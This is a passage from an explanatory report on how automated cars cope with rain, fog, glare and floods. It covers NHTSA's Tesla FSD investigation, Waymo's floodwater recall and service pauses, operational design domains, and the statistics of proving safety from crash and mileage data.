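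Stopping is also risky. A car that stops in its lane during a downpour becomes an obstacle for drivers who can hardly see it. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is safer, but the car has to find the shoulder using the same sensors that caused the alarm. Slowing down early avoids some of the risk because it shortens the braking distance and gives the monitor and the person more time.

### Writing down where the car may drive

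Developers can also specify in advance the conditions in which the car may drive, known as its operational design domain. Under the engineering standard SAE J3016, these conditions include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. A domain might allow daylight driving in rain of up to 7.6 mm per hour. The car could check these limits with a clock and a rain sensor, without relying on its driving network to estimate how well it can perform.

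A network may fail in conditions that its written domain permits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two kinds of gap inside the domain. The training data may cover some permitted conditions poorly, as when a domain includes moderate rain but the recordings contain only a few minutes of it. Or the data may be adequate but the network may have failed to learn from it. A rain sensor would raise no alarm in either case. An OOD detector could reveal the missing data, but it might well treat the badly learned cases as familiar.

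Ryan and McDermid raised a more basic objection in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (2024). People describe a domain in human categories, such as fog, rain and road type, while a network receives arrays of numbers. They warn against assuming that the conditions that are hard for people are also the hard ones for a network. In one of their examples, a detector labelled street art on a building as a bus, a mistake that restricting the system to certain weather would not prevent.

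The BLIP-2 policy in VISTA did worse in a dry city by day than in the same kind of city in rain or at night, so an operating domain limited to dry daylight would have kept the condition it handled worst. A rainfall limit in millimetres per hour is also crude for sensors, because it ignores drop size.

That is a reason to test the written limits rather than drop them. Rain lengthens braking distances whatever the network perceives, and regulators and owners can understand a written limit. Ryan and McDermid want developers to start with the human description, then test the trained network to find where it works and build monitors to cover the gaps. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Developers would also have to repeat this work whenever they update the network, because retraining can change where it fails even if the written domain stays the same.

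## Deployed vehicles in bad weather: investigations, recalls and crash records

Companies with vehicles on public roads already rely on both monitors and written limits. The US road safety regulator is investigating whether Tesla's monitor warns drivers too late in glare, fog and dust. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled its driving software after one of its cars detected floodwater on a road and drove into it.

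### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person has to supervise it. In mid-2021, Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to identify when the cameras' visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions reduced visibility. In one, the car killed a pedestrian. *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026) reports that the victim was a 71-year-old woman who had got out to help direct traffic after an earlier crash on an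 Arizona highway. Tesla has since settled with her family.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more in-depth investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Six more incidents are under review. In the crashes NHTSA had examined, the monitor either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

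Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting.

NHTSA has also narrowed its description of the alleged defect. In 2024 it described a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility, which it narrowed in 2026 to a failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. Better visibility monitoring and warnings could therefore resolve the alleged defect even if FSD still could not detect the vehicle ahead.

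### Tesla's response

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if those cars had had it. The update might not have prevented those three, and the estimate implies that the other six would have happened anyway.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also announced in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which it says eliminates the harm that glare does to its cameras. NHTSA remains concerned about the monitor, with or without the update. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

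Tesla states on its website that FSD needs active supervision and does not make a car autonomous, but other company statements give a different impression. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 of its public claims are accurate. One is a reply by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, to a post that said FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes this may watch the road less closely and respond more slowly to a late alert. Topka (2025), who heads NHTSA's defects office, had already questioned a statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

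In another of the 15 claims, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concluded that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, however rare. That rate is about 200 million miles a day, so the fleet must drive through a great deal of fog. But a network learns from fog only if the recordings enter its training data with correct labels, so mileage alone doesn't support Tesla's conclusion. Tesla's difficulty in finding its own low-visibility crashes suggests that labelling is a weak point.

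### What NHTSA wants to know

Some of NHTSA's questions could help establish why the crashes happened. The agency asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust were in the data Tesla used to train and test two versions of the monitor, and how often each version gave correct and false alarms. It also asks how far away the system can detect an object in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare, and how long after the first sign of an obstruction the alert appears.

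NHTSA also asks for details of every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, including any rise in missed hazards, because reducing false alarms usually means missing more hazards. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

The investigation is mostly not about rain, because NHTSA defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear" and notes in a footnote that windscreen wipers may clear ordinary rain. Rain as heavy as in the Singapore recordings could count, since new drops covered the windscreen almost as soon as the wipers had passed.

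Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA gave the company until 23 September to answer the question about false alarms. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA typically completes this kind of analysis within 18 months, which would be September 2027, and then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？*, an AI-generated article from 试驾备忘录 (2026) on the Chinese portal Sina, reports that the case was still open on 5 December 2026 and that Tesla's November update changed how FSD controls speed in bad weather.

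### The car that recognised the flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph (64 km/h) road. ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* places the incident in San Antonio and reports no injuries. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed".

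So the car detected the floodwater but responded wrongly, and a monitor that only warned of floodwater would not have helped. Slowing down is a sensible response to most uncertainty on the road, but it doesn't remove the danger of driving into deep water.

A simple calculation shows why the car should have stopped. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, C the cost of driving into deep water, and c the cost of stopping or turning back. Driving in has an expected cost of pC, so the car should stop whenever

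p > c / C.

If getting stuck in deep water is 100 times as bad as a detour, the car should stop whenever the probability of getting stuck is above 1%. When the car has classified the water as potentially untraversable, that probability is presumably well above 1%.

On a fast road, c is larger because another vehicle could hit a stopped car from behind. This might explain why the recall concerns only higher-speed roads, but Waymo left blank the report's field for the cause of the defect. The car may have learned the response from data with few floods, or engineers may have written a rule that was wrong for deep water.

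### The recall and the storms that followed

The recall covers 3,791 driving systems, and Waymo estimates that all of them have the defect. If one human driver misjudges a flood, other drivers may not, but cars with the same software may all make the same mistake. Shared software also lets a company change every car at once. Waymo restricted the whole fleet on the day of the incident, four days before its safety board decided on a recall.

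As an interim remedy, these restrictions used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. They narrowed the operational design domain but did not change how the car responds to a flood. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, notes that the final remedy was still under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo also suspended its San Antonio service for weeks, its longest shutdown up to then.

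On 20 May, a month after the limits took effect, another empty Waymo drove into a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Waymo stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, having already paused it in San Antonio, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* reports that the storm also held up at least one other Waymo. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo was by then updating its software for "flooded road detection". The car in San Antonio had detected the water at least well enough to slow down, so either the phrase is a loose name for the whole flooding problem or the cars sometimes also failed to detect the water.

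Floods stopped Waymo cars again on 18 November 2026, this time in San Francisco. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. One blocked the intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled about five kilometres away, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents. Waymo suspended the service at around 11 a.m. It said it had tracked the storm in advance and already reduced its fleet.

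It is unclear from the reports whether these cars repeated the San Antonio car's mistake by driving into the water and stalling. They may have made a different mistake, or none. If a car stopped at the edge of the water, it did what the San Antonio car should have done, even though stopping caused a traffic jam.

Seven months after the San Antonio flood, Waymo was still keeping its cars parked during the worst storms. It paused its Bay Area service ahead of the next storm, from 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of severe rain and exceptionally high tides. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) adds that the city had asked people to avoid nonessential travel.

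### How Waymo tests for new weather

Six months before the San Antonio flood, Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) stated that its cars could already handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. It then described how the company was preparing them for snow:

1. Waymo first divides the condition into types. For snow, these range from a light dusting to a whiteout, with ice, slush or tyre tracks on the road. Its cars had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in places such as Michigan and upstate New York.
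2. It adapts a single driving system for every city. The system combines cameras, lidar and radar, keeps them clean with heaters and other devices, and distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road. When it detects low grip, it changes its speed, acceleration and braking.
3. It tests the system on real roads, on closed courses and in simulation. The closed courses include loss of grip on ice, and the simulations include a rare snowfall in New Orleans.
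4. It opens the service with rules about the local conditions in which the cars may drive.

The process covers both the appearance and the physics of snow, and the three kinds of test make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, a closed course has real ice, and a simulator adds many kinds of street that the course lacks. But the post gives no failure rates and no standard that a car must meet before carrying passengers, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are.

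Waymo's list of conditions included rain but didn't mention floods, and its cars later failed in floodwater. Testing by named weather type can miss such cases, because a car might drive a million miles in rain without meeting deep water on a fast road.

The rules in the fourth step need accurate local weather data, which can be hard to get. Waymo (2022) explained that most weather stations are at places like airports, and that conditions can differ between places as close as San Francisco's airport and the city's Sunset district. One station in the region stands on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the clouds. Waymo therefore uses its own cars as mobile weather stations. This should help it notice rain that has begun, but a car that measures heavy rain may already be on a road about to flood.

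### Crashes in rain, without the miles

The most direct way to measure how automated cars cope with rain would be to divide their crashes in rain by the miles they drive in rain. The crash count is partly public, because companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA on a form that has a field for weather, but the mileage is much harder to find.

In *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (2024), Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding tried to compare crash risk without mileage data. They matched crashes that had happened in similar circumstances, using records of about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. They concluded that vehicles with advanced driving systems were less likely to crash than human-driven ones in most situations. The exceptions were at dawn and dusk, when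 they were 5.25 times as likely to crash, and when turning, when they were 1.98 times as likely.

A sample containing only crashes can't separate how dangerous a condition is from how often the cars drive in it. If rain accounted for 5% of automated crashes and 10% of human ones, the automated cars might be safer in rain, or they might do a smaller share of their driving in it. Similarly, a test fleet that drove mainly in the early morning and evening would have many of its crashes at dawn and dusk. The study also covers older systems, since all its crashes happened before mid-2024.

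Most newer figures have the same gap. Waymo reported over 100 million driverless miles in a 2025 post but did not break the total down by weather. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for miles by month, vehicle model and driving mode, but not by visibility, so even full answers would not let it calculate a crash rate for FSD in fog. Dividing the nine crashes by the 3.2 million vehicles would not give that rate either, because the vehicle total includes every Tesla in which somebody has ever activated FSD, however briefly.

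### When the fleet stays at home

A crash rate for rain could still mislead if the fleet avoids the worst of it. Suppose robotaxis and human drivers are equally safe in all weather, with 2 crashes per million miles in light rain and 8 in storms. Human drivers do a fifth of their rainy driving in storms, so their overall rate in rain is

0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 crashes per million miles.

Robotaxis that stay parked during storms can look safer in rain than human drivers without driving any better. If both have 2 crashes per million miles in light rain, but storms raise the human rate across all rain to 3.2, the robotaxis look 38% safer. They would still look 22% safer if they had 2.5 crashes per million miles in light rain, 25% more than human drivers in the same conditions.

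The type of driver and the severity of the rain vary together, so a simple comparison confounds their effects. Waymo's pauses in May and November 2026 contribute to this problem by removing severe weather from its record. KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* describes an earlier pause, over a flash flood warning, that had the same effect.

Researchers can reduce confounding by comparing crashes and miles at the same rainfall, on the same kinds of road and at the same times of day. But the robotaxis have driven almost no miles in storms. The same lack of overlap made it impossible to reweight sunny recordings to represent rain.

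The few storm miles that remain are also not typical, because many of them will come from storms that arrived earlier or grew stronger than forecast, while the cars were still out. A crash rate based on those miles could overstate how often the cars would crash if they drove through every storm.

Avoiding bad weather makes passengers safer, since a parked taxi cannot drive into a flood. But somebody who needs to travel may take a human-driven car instead, and the risk of that trip will not appear in the robotaxi company's record. The benefit also depends on pausing in time, which did not happen everywhere in San Francisco on 18 November.

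### How many rainy miles are enough?

Suppose a company did keep a count of its rainy miles and had no crashes in them. Let p be the chance of a crash in any one mile. If the miles are independent, the chance of driving n miles without a crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

The 95% upper confidence limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn = 3.0, and so

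p ≤ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A million rainy miles without a crash are compatible with a true rate of up to 3 per million miles, which is above the average human rate. American drivers have very roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, one injury crash per 2 million miles and one death per 80 million miles, across all weather. The table gives the number of incident-free miles a company would need to show its cars do better than each of these rates in rain, assuming 5% of its miles are rainy.

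| Claim about driving in rain | Rainy miles without such an event | Total miles driven |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one crash per 500,000 miles | 1.5 million | 30 million |
| Less than one injury crash per 2 million miles | 6 million | 120 million |
| Less than one death per 80 million miles | 240 million | 4.8 billion |

At the same 5%, 100 million miles would include 5 million in rain, which could be enough for the first claim but not for the other two. For snow, Waymo's 2025 post reports only tens of thousands of miles. Driving 50,000 miles in snow without a crash would show only that the crash rate was no higher than 60 per million miles, about 30 times the human average. Road driving on that scale is useful for training and for finding problems, but nearly all the evidence that the cars are safe in snow would have to come from closed courses and simulation.

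A safe car can also fail such a test. If its true rate were one crash per 5 million rainy miles, a tenth of the human average, it would have a 26% chance of at least one crash in 1.5 million miles. After one crash, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would need 2.4 million miles in total to make the same claim.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays the same, which is doubtful. Companies keep updating their software, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. Miles driven in light rain don't show how a car will handle a cloudburst. The miles aren't independent either, because a thousand cars in one storm face the same flooded streets with the same software. It may be better to count storms. After 60 storms in which no car drove into a flood, the chance that a car does so in the next storm could still be as high as 3/60, or 5%.

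The natural way to measure failures like the one in San Antonio is per flooded road encountered, rather than per mile or per storm. To show that its cars enter deep water less than once in 1,000 encounters, Waymo would need 3,000 encounters without a failure. No company would wait for that many on public roads, so evidence for this claim too must come from simulated floods and test tracks.

### Which failures come from distribution shift?

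A crash in fog may have causes other than a failure to generalise. To attribute it to distribution shift, investigators would need to know that fog was rare or different in the training data, and that the same system would have coped with the same situation in clear air. Evidence that more training in fog removes the problem would also help. A crash report cannot provide the comparison with clear air, but researchers can make it in a simulator by running the same route in both conditions.

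The Tesla crashes in which conditions impaired the cameras and FSD did not detect the vehicle ahead are the best candidates for a failure to generalise. But NHTSA describes glare, fog and dust as relatively common, so Tesla's training data may well contain many examples. The cameras may instead have lost the information. If glare washed out the part of the image that contained the other vehicle, training on similar images could not recover it, though radar might detect the vehicle. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras.

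Tesla's claim about photon-counting suggests a third possibility: if the new processing does eliminate the effect of glare, then the sensor was already recording the vehicle and an earlier processing step discarded that information. The number of fog, glare and dust images in Tesla's data would help to choose between these explanations, since shift would be much more likely if there were only a handful.

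The late warnings are a separate failure. The monitor may not have detected the unfamiliar conditions, which would be another case of distribution shift. Or it may have detected them, but its output stayed below a warning threshold that engineers had set high to avoid false alarms. Distribution shift does not explain the softer colour or the missing chime, which were design choices.

The car's perception in the San Antonio flood generalised well enough to identify the water as a possible danger, so this was not the standard example of a system failing in unfamiliar weather. Distribution shift could still be the cause if the car's decision came from a learned policy trained on few examples of floods. Driving models in CARLA likewise did worst when a situation required an action they had rarely or never seen in training. But if the decision came from a rule that engineers had written, the rule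 was wrong in any weather and the flood exposed the mistake. Only Waymo can tell which, and it did not disclose this in its recall report.

In Atlanta, the written limits also failed, because they allowed a car near a flood it could not handle. Whoever set them misjudged where the danger would be, whatever the driving software then did. The San Francisco cars can't be classified until it is clear whether they stopped to avoid the water or stopped after driving into it.

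The companies could settle several of these questions with recordings they already have. Tesla could replay a crash with the glare removed from the images and check whether FSD then detects the vehicle ahead. If it does, glare caused the original failure. Tesla could then train the network on more glare and replay the original images to find out whether FSD needed more training data or a second sensor.
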